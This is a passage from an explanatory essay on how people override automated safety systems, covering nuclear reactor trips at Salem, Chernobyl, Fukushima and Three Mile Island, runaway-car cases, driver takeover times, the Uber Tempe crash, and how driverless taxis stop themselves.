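| Signals needed for a trip | Missed trips per million demands, independent failures | Missed trips per million, 5% common-cause share | Chance of a false stop |
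|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 51 | 2% |
| 2 of 2 | 2,000 | 1,950 | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 3 | 53 | 0.03% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.004 | 50 | 0.06% |

With two channels, a designer has to choose between reducing missed trips and reducing false stops. A third channel allows two-out-of-three voting, which makes both rare. When common-cause failures are included, a fourth channel barely changes the number of missed trips, but it lets technicians take one channel out for testing while the other three continue two-out-of-three voting.

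After a false stop, the plant's owner loses a day or more of output, and the pumps and valves have to handle a sudden change. A designer therefore can't simply choose the most sensitive arrangement.

### Salem

The breakers act after the channels vote, so the calculations for the channels do not cover them. In February 1983, both breakers at Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey twice failed to open on an automatic signal within four days.

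On 22 February the reactor was starting up and had reached 20 per cent power when it lost one of its electrical supplies. The water level in the steam generators fell quickly. According to the NRC, the operators tripped the reactor by hand because of the falling level, three seconds after the automatic trip signal had reached the breakers without effect. The manual trip came so soon afterwards that nobody noticed the automatic one had failed, and the plant started up again.

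On 25 February the water level fell too low during another startup, and both breakers again stayed closed. The operators tripped the reactor about 30 seconds later, according to *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*, a later report on the breaker failures, or 25 seconds later, according to the utility's account in the NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1983). The reactor was at about 12 per cent power, and the same delay at full power would have been much more dangerous.

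Each breaker had an undervoltage attachment, a coil that held back a latch while the coil had power. When the automatic system cut the power, the latch was supposed to move and open the breaker. The latches stuck, which the NRC's *Issue 75* attributes to excessive wear caused by improper maintenance. The coils had lost power as intended, but the fail-safe design, which protected against electrical faults, did not protect against friction.

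The breakers also had a shunt trip, a second coil that opens the breaker when it receives current. The manual switch energised this coil, but the NRC found that the automatic signal operated only the undervoltage attachment. That attachment was designed to work without power but had failed, so the operators stopped the reactor with the shunt trip, which needed power.

There had been several warnings. A test at Salem's second reactor had failed in August 1982, and on 6 January 1983 one of that reactor's breakers did not open on an automatic signal. Staff then serviced the breakers at Unit 1, but the work orders classed the job as not safety-related, so it got no quality assurance review. *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event*, on the educational website What is Nuclear, also lists the manufacturer's poor control of technical information among the causes. Other plants had reported failures of one breaker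 in a pair, and the NRC's *Failures of the Undervoltage, Trip Function of Reactor Trip System Breakers* (1983) adds failures at San Onofre 2 and 3 in California.

When two breakers are identical and have had the same maintenance, the failure of one is evidence that the other is in poor condition, even if the other opened when needed. If each breaker failed once in 1,000 demands and the failures were independent, both would fail on the same demand once in a million times, and on two demands in a row once in a trillion.

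After Salem, plants connected the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well. In 1984, after years of debate, the NRC adopted a rule, 10 CFR 50.62, for cases where a trip fails altogether, which engineers call an anticipated transient without scram, or ATWS. Pressurised-water reactors must have equipment that is separate from the trip system and different in design to start the back-up water supply to the steam generators and shut down the turbine. Those from two of the three American manufacturers also need a second, different way of cutting power to the rods. Boiling-water reactors need another way of inserting the rods, an automatic trip of the pumps circulating water through the core, and a system that injects a neutron-absorbing boron solution.

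The rule requires Westinghouse plants such as Salem to have equipment that limits the damage if the rods fail to drop, while the operators deal with the failure. These plants did not have to add a second trip system.

### Keeping the manual trip separate from the software

Salem's operators could stop the reactor because their manual command opened the breakers through a separate mechanism. American regulators had already called for manual controls in 1973, when the AEC, the NRC's predecessor, published a guide on starting each protective action by hand. The guide applied a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) under which no single failure could disable the protection. IEEE 603 later replaced that standard.

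The NRC's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (2008), a draft revision of the 1973 guide, explains how a manual control should work in a plant with digital protection. The control should be in the control room, where the operator can easily reach it and see the relevant displays. It should start everything the automatic signal would start, including supporting equipment, with as few operator actions as possible. The manual and automatic systems should share very little equipment, preferably only the final devices, such as breakers, and the machinery they operate. The manual signal should join after the digital system's outputs so that it bypasses the software. The NRC (2010) announced the final version that June.

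Software needs this separation because one hidden defect can make every copy fail together, as it could in the F-8's three identical computers. The NRC's review guidance also describes this risk. If four channels run the same faulty program and receive similar readings, all four may miss the same emergency, and voting among them would not catch the error. A plant can have this weakness and still meet the usual requirement that no single failure may disable its protection because, according to the NRC draft, a digital common-cause failure does not count as a single failure.

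Manual controls can be independent of the plant's main protection software and still use some software. The draft also accepts controls that work through simple, dedicated digital equipment of a different design. This is weaker than a switch wired to a breaker, but a small program that does one thing is much easier to check than a whole protection system.

### US policy on common-cause failure

The NRC has had a separate policy on common-cause failure in digital systems since 1993. In a memorandum to NRC staff, Veil (2023), in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control*, set out the current version, which the commissioners had approved that May. It requires an applicant to do four things:

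1. Assess whether the plant has enough layers of protection, of sufficiently different kinds, with an effort that matches the risk.
2. Analyse each common-cause failure that could occur, using realistic calculations, estimates of risk, or both.
3. Show that each failure is preventable, that the plant can limit its effects, or that it poses no significant risk. If the applicant can't show this for a risk-significant failure, the plant must have a different means of doing the job, which may be automatic or manual.
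4. Provide displays and controls in the main control room that the same failure is unlikely to disable, so that operators can start the critical safety functions by hand.

The policy still does not require hardwired manual controls. It also allows an applicant to propose another approach to the fourth point if the design is equally safe.

The main change in 2023 let applicants use risk estimates to justify how much diversity a plant needs. This is reasonable for minor functions, because every added system costs money, needs maintenance and can itself cause a false stop. But the estimate depends heavily on *β*, the common-cause share. In the four-channel example, lowering *β* from 5 per cent to 1 per cent makes the system look almost five times safer without any change to the equipment. Serious software failures in reactor protection are rare, so engineers have little data for estimating *β*.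 The fourth point is valuable because a separate manual control helps even when the estimate is wrong.

### Digital upgrades in 2025 and 2026

Many American reactors still use analogue controls. On 2 January 2026 the NRC amended the licences of the two boiling-water reactors at Limerick in Pennsylvania to let the plant replace multiple analogue safety systems with a single digital one. Limerick is the first operating plant to receive such authorisation, according to the NRC (2026). Its owner, Constellation (2026), puts the cost at $167 million. Constellation applied in September 2022, so approval took more than three years.

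Merging several safety systems makes a common-cause failure more serious, since one software defect could affect functions that used to run on separate equipment. *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (Schumacher, 2024) describes how the Limerick plant addresses this risk with a separate control system called Ovation, which runs a diverse protection system, the functions that the ATWS rule requires, and aids that automate some operator tasks. Ovation is digital too, so its value as a back-up depends on the two systems not sharing a defect. An Ovation failure could also disable several back-ups at once, though this would matter most if the main protection system failed at the same time.

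The NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026) reclassifies the equipment that now performs the ATWS functions as not safety-related, which the 2023 policy allows for a back-up of sufficient quality. It also ends several periodic tests. Digital systems can check their own electronics continuously, but these checks would not find a worn latch like those at Salem. Constellation must finish testing critical components against earthquakes, environmental conditions and electromagnetic interference before each reactor restarts with the new system.

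The general rules are also changing. In December 2025 the NRC (2025) proposed adopting the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, and a timeline by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank, lists 30 October 2026 for the final rule. The accompanying draft, the NRC's *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), treats only one sentence of the new clause on common-cause failure as a requirement, which is that designers must address such failures if they could weaken or defeat a safety function. The NRC regards the methods in the rest of the clause as guidance. The draft also calls for each channel to process its signals independently, so that a fault in the data links between channels cannot spread.

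A much wider proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let applicants depart from the agency's General Design Criteria without a formal exemption. One of those criteria requires diversity in protection systems as far as practical. If the NRC adopts the change, applicants could argue more easily for less diversity, and the result would depend on how strictly NRC staff judge each case.

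### Chernobyl's shutdown button

The automatic trip at Salem did not shut down the reactor. On 26 April 1986, the operators' shutdown command at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, probably increased the reactor's power.

The cause was the shape of the control rods. In this type of reactor, the RBMK, water cools the fuel and absorbs some neutrons, while graphite absorbs far fewer. Each main control rod had a long section of neutron absorber with a graphite section hanging below it. The graphite kept water out of the rod's channel when the absorber was withdrawn, so that inserting the absorber would have a greater effect.

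When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite section sat in the middle of the core with about 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Pressing the shutdown button, AZ-5, drove the rods down. The graphite then pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel, so the bottom of the core lost some neutron absorption before the absorber had travelled far into the top. The chain reaction therefore slowed in the upper part of the core and sped up in the lower part.

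When many rods were already partly inserted, this effect was small. But that night, during a test at low power, the operators had withdrawn almost all of the reactor's 211 rods. Later calculations put the remaining margin at the equivalent of about eight inserted rods, below the required minimum of 15. Pressing the button sent many rods down from the top together. As the power rose, more water boiled, and because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the power rose further.

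The rods moved at about 0.4 metres per second, so the graphite needed about three seconds to clear the 1.25 metres of water. Full insertion took about 18 seconds. An operator pressed the button at 01:23:40, and three seconds later alarms went off because the power was too high and rising too fast. The reactor exploded within seconds, with the rods only partly inserted. It is still uncertain how much of the surge came from the rods and how much from water that was already close to boiling as the pumps slowed.

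Engineers had seen the effect in 1983 during tests of another RBMK, at Ignalina in Lithuania, but Chernobyl's operators did not know about it. They had reason to believe the button would make the reactor safer whatever state it was in. After the accident, engineers changed the rods to remove the column of water beneath them, made them move faster, and required operators to keep more of them in the core.

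### Heat after shutdown

A successful trip ends the chain reaction but not the production of heat. The nuclei left behind by fission are radioactive, and their decay continues to warm the fuel. No control rod affects this. A common approximation gives the decay heat *P* as a share of the earlier power *P₀*:

*P/P₀ = 0.0622 [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]*

Here *t* is the time since shutdown and *T* is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. For a core that produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year, the formula gives these values:

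| Time since shutdown | Decay heat |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 76 MW |
| 1 hour | 30 MW |
| 1 day | 13 MW |
| 1 week | 7 MW |
| 30 days | 4 MW |

The heat falls quickly at first and then very slowly. Boiling away a kilogram of water that is already at boiling point takes about 2.26 megajoules at atmospheric pressure, so an hour after shutdown the core can boil away about 48 tonnes an hour. After a day it can still boil away 21 tonnes an hour. If nobody replaces the water or removes the heat, the fuel eventually becomes uncovered, overheats and melts.

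### Fukushima's isolation valves

The three running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down automatically when the earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. The tsunami arrived about 50 minutes later. By the formula, Unit 1 was then still producing about 14 megawatts of heat, compared with its rated 1,380 megawatts.

Unit 1 had two isolation condensers to remove this heat. Steam from the reactor rose through a pipe to a tank of cool water, condensed there, and flowed back as water under gravity. The condensers needed no pumps, but the valves in their pipes had to be open.

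The pipes were also a hazard because they carried reactor steam outside the containment, the strong enclosure around the reactor, so a broken pipe could have released radioactive steam. The designers added circuits that detected a break and closed the valves. If the circuits lost their control power, they also signalled the valves to close, in case there was a break they could no longer detect.

When the tsunami flooded the plant's batteries, the circuits lost power, which triggered the valves to close. The designers had to choose one position for a loss of power, and they chose closed, which is the safe position when a pipe has broken. But no pipe had broken, and the hot reactor, now without electricity, needed the valves open for cooling.

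The operators had also stopped the condensers shortly before the tsunami. To avoid straining the metal, their procedure limited how fast the reactor could cool, so they were opening and closing a valve to control the rate. The valve was closed when the flooding came. The control room then lost its lights and instruments, so the operators could not tell whether the valves were open. None of the operators had used the condensers in a real emergency.

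Some power to the indicators returned in the evening, and the operators reopened the outer valves. They saw steam from the condenser for only a short time. By the time they reopened the valves, the fuel was probably damaged or close to it. Investigators could not establish how far the valves inside the containment had closed before they lost power.

The trip at Unit 1 needed no electricity, and the valves worked as designed. Valves that stayed open would have carried their own risk, because they could have let steam escape from a broken pipe. Designers could reduce the conflict by adding a valve that operators can reach and turn by hand after a power failure, or by giving the circuits that detect a break separate batteries.

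### Three Mile Island and actions that run to completion

At Fukushima, equipment shut off cooling that the operators wanted, whereas at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania the cooling started automatically, as it should have, and the operators then cut it back.

On 28 March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island lost its normal supply of water to the steam generators. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor tripped within about eight seconds. The valve should have closed again as the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water began to escape. A light in the control room went out when the signal holding the valve open stopped, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

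After about two minutes, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor. Less than three minutes later, the operators shut down one pump and sharply reduced the flow from the others. The water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure, was high and rising, and they had learned in training never to let it fill completely. They inferred that the reactor held too much water, but the leak was at the top of the pressuriser and was drawing water up into the tank while the reactor emptied.

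After about two hours and 20 minutes, somebody stopped the leak by closing a second valve. About half of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have remained minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running.

The operators had the authority and ability to override the pumps and did so promptly, but they misjudged the reactor's condition. The risk of such a mistake is the main argument for making some protective actions hard to interrupt. IEEE 603 requires that a protective action, once started, continue until it is complete, whether a person or the automatic system started it.

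There is also a technical reason to let a safety action run to completion once it has started. Suppose low pressure starts an emergency pump. If the pump ran only while the low-pressure signal lasted, it would stop once it had raised the pressure, then start again when the pressure fell. Valves could also be left halfway through a sequence that is safe only at its end. Letting the action finish avoids both problems, and an operator who presses the button needn't keep holding it.

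The NRC draft allows exceptions to the requirement. Automatic interlocks may interrupt a sequence to protect equipment, and operators may intervene deliberately when a procedure calls for it, for example after the crew has verified that the action was a false start. These exceptions are sensible, since pumping water into a healthy reactor for hours would cause other problems. But they also leave room for a mistake like the one at Three Mile Island if a procedure relies on a misleading sign. The crew at Fukushima was following a procedure when it stopped the condensers, and that procedure was reasonable until the power failed.

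The F-16's Auto GCAS, by contrast, lets the pilot cancel a recovery, because a false one could kill within seconds. If a false reactor trip runs to completion, the plant usually loses only electricity generation, so there is much less reason to let anyone stop it halfway.

### How long operators have to act

Plant designers also have to decide which protective actions they can leave to people. Under the NRC draft, they should consider how much time an operator would have to analyse the problem and respond, normally 30 minutes unless the designer justifies another figure. If harm could come sooner, the action should normally be automatic, with manual control as a back-up.

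Operators can act in much less than 30 minutes. Those at Salem took about half a minute, without knowing that the automatic trip had failed. The 30 minutes gives a crew time to sort through alarms, find the right procedure and perhaps correct a first mistake. It is 600 times the three seconds that Boeing allowed 737 MAX pilots, though pilots near the ground don't have half an hour to act.

The extra time helps only if the operators can find out what is wrong. The crew at Three Mile Island had far more than 30 minutes to restore the flow of water and save the core, but the relief valve's indicator light showed the command sent to the valve, not its position.

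## Taking back control of a car

A driver usually has a few seconds to work out what has gone wrong and has probably never practised for the emergency, while the operators of a nuclear plant may have half an hour. But a car can nearly always stop, which an aircraft in flight cannot do. Whether it stops in time depends on how soon the driver acts and whether the brakes, steering and off switch still work.

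### The Lexus crash near San Diego

On 28 August 2009, an off-duty highway patrol officer was driving three relatives through Santee, near San Diego, in a Lexus ES 350 on loan from a dealership. A passenger phoned emergency services to say the accelerator was stuck. At the end of the freeway the car hit another vehicle, left the road and caught fire, killing all four occupants.

According to the sheriff's account, which Hill (2009) sent to federal investigators, the car was travelling at 113 miles per hour or more. The rubber floor mat came from a different Lexus model and nobody had clipped it down. The fire had fused the accelerator pedal to the mat. The brake pads had melted in a way that suggested long, hard braking. The driver may have nearly stopped the car at one point. One witness remembered it rolling along the hard shoulder at about 25 miles per hour with its hazard lights on, up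 to a minute before it overtook her at 80 or more.

Brakes can normally overpower an engine. Suppose a car of 1,700 kilograms is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour) and 200 kilowatts reach its wheels. Force is power divided by speed, so the engine pushes with about 6,700 newtons, enough to accelerate the car at 3.9 metres per second squared. A firm push on the brake pedal might slow the car at 9 metres per second squared with the engine idling, and still slow it at 5.1 with the throttle wide open.

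That calculation assumes the brake booster is working. A petrol engine creates a partial vacuum as it draws air past a nearly closed throttle, and the booster uses this vacuum to multiply the force of the driver's foot. With the throttle wide open, the engine produces too little vacuum to replenish the booster, so the driver gets full assistance only on the first press, and pumping the pedal uses up the remaining vacuum. In the Toyota Camrys tested for *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011), a report by the US road-safety agency NHTSA, the booster multiplied the driver's force five or six times. Without it, the push in the example above would produce only about 1.6 metres per second squared of braking, and the car would keep accelerating.

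The agency had already tested a Lexus like the one in Santee. According to NHTSA's *2007 Lexus ES-350 Unintended Acceleration*, stopping the car with a trapped accelerator took more than 150 pounds of force on the brake pedal, compared with 30 pounds normally. The stopping distance grew from less than 200 feet to more than 1,000 feet.

A driver in this position should therefore press the brake hard once and hold it down. Many instead start by using the brake to hold their speed down in traffic, and by the time they decide to stop, the booster is empty and the brakes are hot.

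### Why the off switch took three seconds

The driver could also have switched off the engine, but the Lexus had a start button instead of a key, and while the car was moving the driver had to hold the button down for three seconds. The delay makes sense as protection against accidental presses, but the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota’s runaway-car worries may not stop at floor mats* calculates that the car would have covered 528 feet in that time. The owner's manual did not mention the delay, and a driver who didn't know about it might have just jabbed at the button.

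Shifting to neutral would have disconnected the engine from the wheels, but many owners told NHTSA that they could not immediately find neutral in the lever's zigzag slot.

When the car skidded in a sharp bend during the tests, its stability control closed the throttle even though the accelerator pedal was still down, and the booster recovered. The throttle opened again once the skid ended. The Lexus's computers could already override a trapped pedal, but nobody had programmed them to do so when the driver braked.

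### The dispute over Toyota's software

After the Santee crash, many people suspected the electronics. In these Toyotas, the accelerator pedal sends an electrical signal to a computer, which opens the throttle with a motor. NHTSA asked NASA to look for a fault that could open the throttle by itself, and both agencies reported in February 2011.

NHTSA searched about 427,000 complaints and found some 9,700 that described unintended acceleration, about 3,050 of them in Toyotas. Among crashes across all makes where it could establish the starting speed, 84 per cent began at a standstill or below 15 miles per hour, often while parking. Vacuum loss and overheating cannot explain brakes that fail on the first press at walking pace. The agency concluded that most of these drivers had pressed the accelerator by mistake. Data recorders from cars it inspected in 2010 supported this conclusion, except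 in one case where a pedal was trapped. The agency blamed floor mats for the rarer and more dangerous high-speed cases.

NASA found no electronic cause of large throttle openings in Toyota cars. Its engineers did find a fault in one pedal, where a hair-thin crystal of tin had grown between two contacts. When they reproduced the fault in a car, slowly pressing the pedal could sometimes make the throttle jump to fully open, without the usual safeguards. Releasing the pedal still closed the throttle. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* also records no consistent rise in complaints when Toyota introduced electronic throttles.

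The transport secretary, Ray LaHood, announced that there was no electronic cause, "period". IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* contrasts this with NASA's more careful position that failing to find a fault did not prove that none could occur. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy critical of the agencies, complained that outsiders could hardly check how the agencies had reached their conclusions.

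The strongest technical criticism is in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* by the engineer Philip Koopman (2014). He had testified for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over a fatal 2007 crash in Oklahoma involving a 2005 Camry. He points out that the pedal had two sensors, but both signals entered the computer through the same part of one chip, so a single fault there could corrupt both. He also says that NASA did not analyse the monitor chip's software and wrongly credited the 2005 car with error-correcting memory. In October 2013 the jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled before the jury could add punitive damages, and still denied that the system was defective.

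Koopman estimates that random hardware faults would cause about 31 dangerous errors a year in one model year of Camrys, roughly 430,000 cars. NASA's figure of one complaint a year per 100,000 vehicles, from all causes, would mean about four complaints a year for the same number of cars. Drivers do not report every incident, but the gap suggests that few such errors end in a runaway car.

The plaintiffs' software expert argued that a task in the main computer had stopped running, leaving the throttle stuck open. As a safeguard, the monitor chip would detect the mismatch when the driver next pressed or released the brake, and close the throttle about a fifth of a second later. Koopman objects that a driver whose foot was already on the brake might have to lift it completely before this worked. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) replies that a driver who was braking when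 the task stopped would probably not have been accelerating, so the throttle would have stuck at idle and the brakes would have worked. Its author later worked for car makers. The reply weakens the account of that one crash, but the design still has the shared input that Koopman criticises.

### Giving the brake priority

Brake-throttle override is software that cuts engine power when the driver presses the brake and the accelerator together. It works whether a mat, a sticky pedal or a faulty sensor is holding the throttle open. But if it runs on the same computer as the throttle, a fault in that computer could also disable the override.

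In 2012, NHTSA proposed making brake-throttle override compulsory. Some drivers objected that they sometimes use both pedals deliberately, such as when changing down in a manual car. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2019) withdrew the proposal because every new light vehicle on the American market had the feature by the 2018 model year. According to Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Withdraws Brake-Throttle Override Mandate* (2019), safety advocates replied that without a rule, manufacturers could drop the feature or sell it as an option.

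The override cannot help a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake and presses only that pedal, because the car receives a clear but mistaken command. If NHTSA's analysis is right, this was the more common kind of crash.

### Steering without a column

An electronic throttle has an obvious safe state, because the engine can drop to low power. Anthony Smith, writing in about 2005 for the engineering firm Ricardo, explains that steering has no such state. A car that loses its steering at speed may leave the road before it can stop, so the steering system has to keep working after a fault, as the flight controls on an Airbus do.

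In a conventional car, a steel column joins the steering wheel to the front wheels, so the driver can still steer, with more effort, if the power assistance fails. Steer-by-wire replaces that connection with sensors that measure how far the driver turns the steering wheel, a computer that calculates the angle for the road wheels, and motors that move them. Another motor turns or resists the steering wheel so that the driver can feel the road.

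Infiniti's 2013 Q50 had electronic steering but kept a steering column as a backup, with a clutch that closed if the electronics failed. Tesla's Cybertruck, on sale since 2023, has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. NIO's ET9 and a version of the Lexus RZ followed in 2025. Drivers of these three vehicles cannot disconnect the computers and steer by muscle.

UN Regulation 79, which applies in Europe and many other countries, has allowed such designs since the mid-2000s. It does not require a mechanical backup, but the car must remain steerable after a failure in the control system. If the system loses its energy source, the car must still be able to complete at least 24 figures of eight at 10 kilometres per hour, with loops 40 metres across. That is about six kilometres of turning, or 36 minutes, which should be enough to reach the side of a road. American standards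 do not require a steering column or this test.

Duplicate steering computers are still vulnerable to common-cause failure. Smith cites a British study in which 44 per cent of control-system failures came from errors in the original specification, and every copy would share those errors.

### Who prevails when the car brakes or steers

Automatic emergency braking uses radar or cameras to detect a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not. Under UN Regulation 152, which covers cars and vans, the driver must be able to interrupt the braking. The driver may do so through any positive action that shows awareness of the danger, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor or using the indicator. The EU has required emergency braking on every new car since July 2024.

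If the car has an off switch for the system, using it must take at least two deliberate actions, and the system must come back on when the driver next starts the car. This protects a commuter who forgets to switch it back on, but does much less for the lorry drivers in Herrmann's example, who forget to reactivate their braking assistant. The corresponding rule for lorries, UN Regulation 131, originally also restored the system at the next ignition. EU law lets a lorry driver drive for four and a half hours before a break, or about 360 kilometres at 80 kilometres per hour, and the system could stay off for all of it. Herrmann's timed button could shorten that time to minutes.

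The United States took a different route. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) recounts that Congress ordered a standard in 2021 and the agency issued the final rule, standard 127, in May 2024. The rule gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply, and a car makers' association challenged it in court in January 2025. The standard's tests include one in which the driver brakes too gently, so light pressure on the brake pedal must not cancel the automatic braking. The test driver has released the accelerator, so the tests do not show whether the driver or the system prevails when the driver is pressing it. The standard also limits false braking. For example, when a car drives over a steel plate in the road, the system must not add 0.25 g or more of deceleration.

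Lane keeping is easier to override because the driver can feel it through the wheel. Regulation 79 limits the force needed to overcome it to 50 newtons, about the weight of five kilograms. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. The driver remains responsible and must be able to override these systems at any time.

Regulation 157 covers systems that let the driver stop watching the road, originally only in slow motorway traffic and since 2023 at up to 130 kilometres per hour. Here the car has more say:

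- Turning the wheel overrides the system only above a threshold of force and duration, so that a knock does not count.
- Braking overrides it if the driver brakes harder than the system.
- Pressing the accelerator may override it, but only within the regulation's safety requirements.
- The car may weaken or suppress any of these inputs if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision.

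The last provision resembles an Airbus hard limit, but an Airbus computer compares a measured angle with a known maximum, while the car has to interpret a whole traffic scene. If it misclassifies a shadow as a barrier, it could resist a driver who is steering away from a real danger.

### How long a takeover takes

Under Regulation 157, a car that needs the driver to take over must issue a request and normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. Experiments, mostly in driving simulators, give some idea of whether ten seconds is enough. The participant reads or plays a game while the car drives, a request to take over sounds, and the researchers measure how long the participant takes to deliberately move the wheel or a pedal.

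A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included a sound or vibration. They were slower when they were holding a phone or looking away from the road.

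Part of that range comes from how much time the experimenters allowed. In 2017 Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over at 70 miles per hour when nothing was wrong, sometimes while they were reading. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The slowest may have seen no reason to hurry, but a designer who plans for the average time would give many of them too little.

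At 30 metres per second, a car travels 90 metres before braking if the driver needs three seconds to take over. Braking at 7 metres per second squared adds another 64 metres, for a total of 154 metres. If the driver needs six seconds, the total is 244 metres. Better brakes could save at most 64 metres in either case. The ten seconds in Regulation 157 correspond to 300 metres at this speed, so the car has to detect that it is reaching its limits well before a person would normally react.

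Drivers can also take hold of the controls before they are able to drive well. Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed over control. A driver with a recorded takeover time of three seconds may therefore be holding the wheel without yet knowing what is in the next lane. Boeing's three-second assumption for the 737 MAX had a similar weakness.

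Simulators are good for comparing one warning with another, because every participant meets the same hazard. They are much less reliable for predicting how long takeovers will take on real roads. Participants know they are in an experiment and that something will probably happen within the hour. They cannot be hurt, and they have not spent six months watching the same system work perfectly.

In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, reported on 14 people who drove Teslas with driver assistance on real roads for about 12,000 miles. The drivers received more than 3,800 warnings to pay attention. They usually responded in about three seconds by nudging the wheel, which was enough to stop the warning but didn't prove that they had looked at the road.

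### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

According to the NTSB, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her movement each time the label changed. It detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber had programmed it to wait one second at that point to avoid braking for false alarms. The operator had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television show. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and braked afterwards.

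The car was travelling at about 19 metres per second. If the operator had seen Herzberg when the system detected her, she would have had more than 100 metres to stop. Reacting in two and a half seconds and braking hard would have taken about 75. The road was dark and a person might have seen Herzberg later than the sensors detected her, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Even full braking at the 1.2-second mark, without the pause, would have reduced the impact speed to under 20 miles per hour.

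The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever Uber's software was driving so that the two systems would not interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash in 20 variations. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber had also removed a human safeguard some months before the crash by reducing the crew from two people to one. The sole operator had to monitor a system that rarely required her to intervene.

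The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this kind of failure 35 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when it fails. People are bad at watching, and research from the 1940s suggested that attention to a display on which little happens fades within about half an hour. People also lose skills they don't use. But operators have to take over when conditions are abnormal, so they need more skill than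 before, even though they now get little practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may require the most investment in training.

Car makers have responded by installing cameras that track the driver's eyes. The car gives a warning or slows down if the driver looks away for too long. This might have prevented the Tempe crash, since the operator looked away repeatedly. But a camera can't detect whether drivers have understood what they are looking at, and monitoring their eyes doesn't help drivers who have lost skill.

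Herrmann argues that people should not have to monitor automation continuously, that intervention should be an exception, and that a system needing constant correction should be redesigned or replaced. He also thinks well-designed interventions can help people keep learning. In his example, a driver pauses an automatic parking manoeuvre while a group of small children walks past, then lets it resume. This works because a parking car moves slowly and the driver chooses when to step in. At motorway speed, the automation determines when the driver must take over, and the driver may be busy with something else, such as an email.

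A better approach is to have the person drive and the machine monitor, as with emergency braking. Computers are suited to monitoring because they do not get bored. The driver stays in practice and already knows the situation when something goes wrong. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimates that emergency braking with a collision warning halves the number of crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. Bainbridge's argument counts against this kind of automation only if drivers start to rely on it and pay less attention.

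Her argument still holds where the machine drives and the person supervises, and car drivers are in some ways in a worse position than the plant operators she had in mind. They have no shift colleagues or refresher training, and traffic usually changes faster than a plant does. The alternative is to stop relying on the driver as the backup, but the car must then be able to stop safely on its own.

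## Stopping a car that has no driver

A driverless taxi has nobody to brake when its software fails, so its designers have divided the driver's override among several parties. The car can stop itself, and a passenger can ask it to pull over. Remote staff can send it guidance, and the company can recall the whole fleet. Police officers and firefighters at the scene can also intervene, and can sometimes move the car by hand.

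### Where a car stops itself

A car that cannot continue its trip stops in a state called a minimal risk condition. The definition by the engineering body SAE International only requires this state to reduce the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible.

The General Motors subsidiary Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, graded faults by how much driving ability the car had left. A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired after a crash in 2023, includes the grades. The two mildest let the car finish its trip or its shift, and the others made it stop:

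| What still works | Where the car stops |
|---|---|
| The main driving system, with reduced performance | A safe place at the side of the road |
| A secondary system, after a partial loss of the main one | A place clear of high-risk areas such as intersections |
| None of the main driving functions | Its own lane, quickly |

After stopping, the car parked, switched on its hazard lights and waited for staff to collect it.

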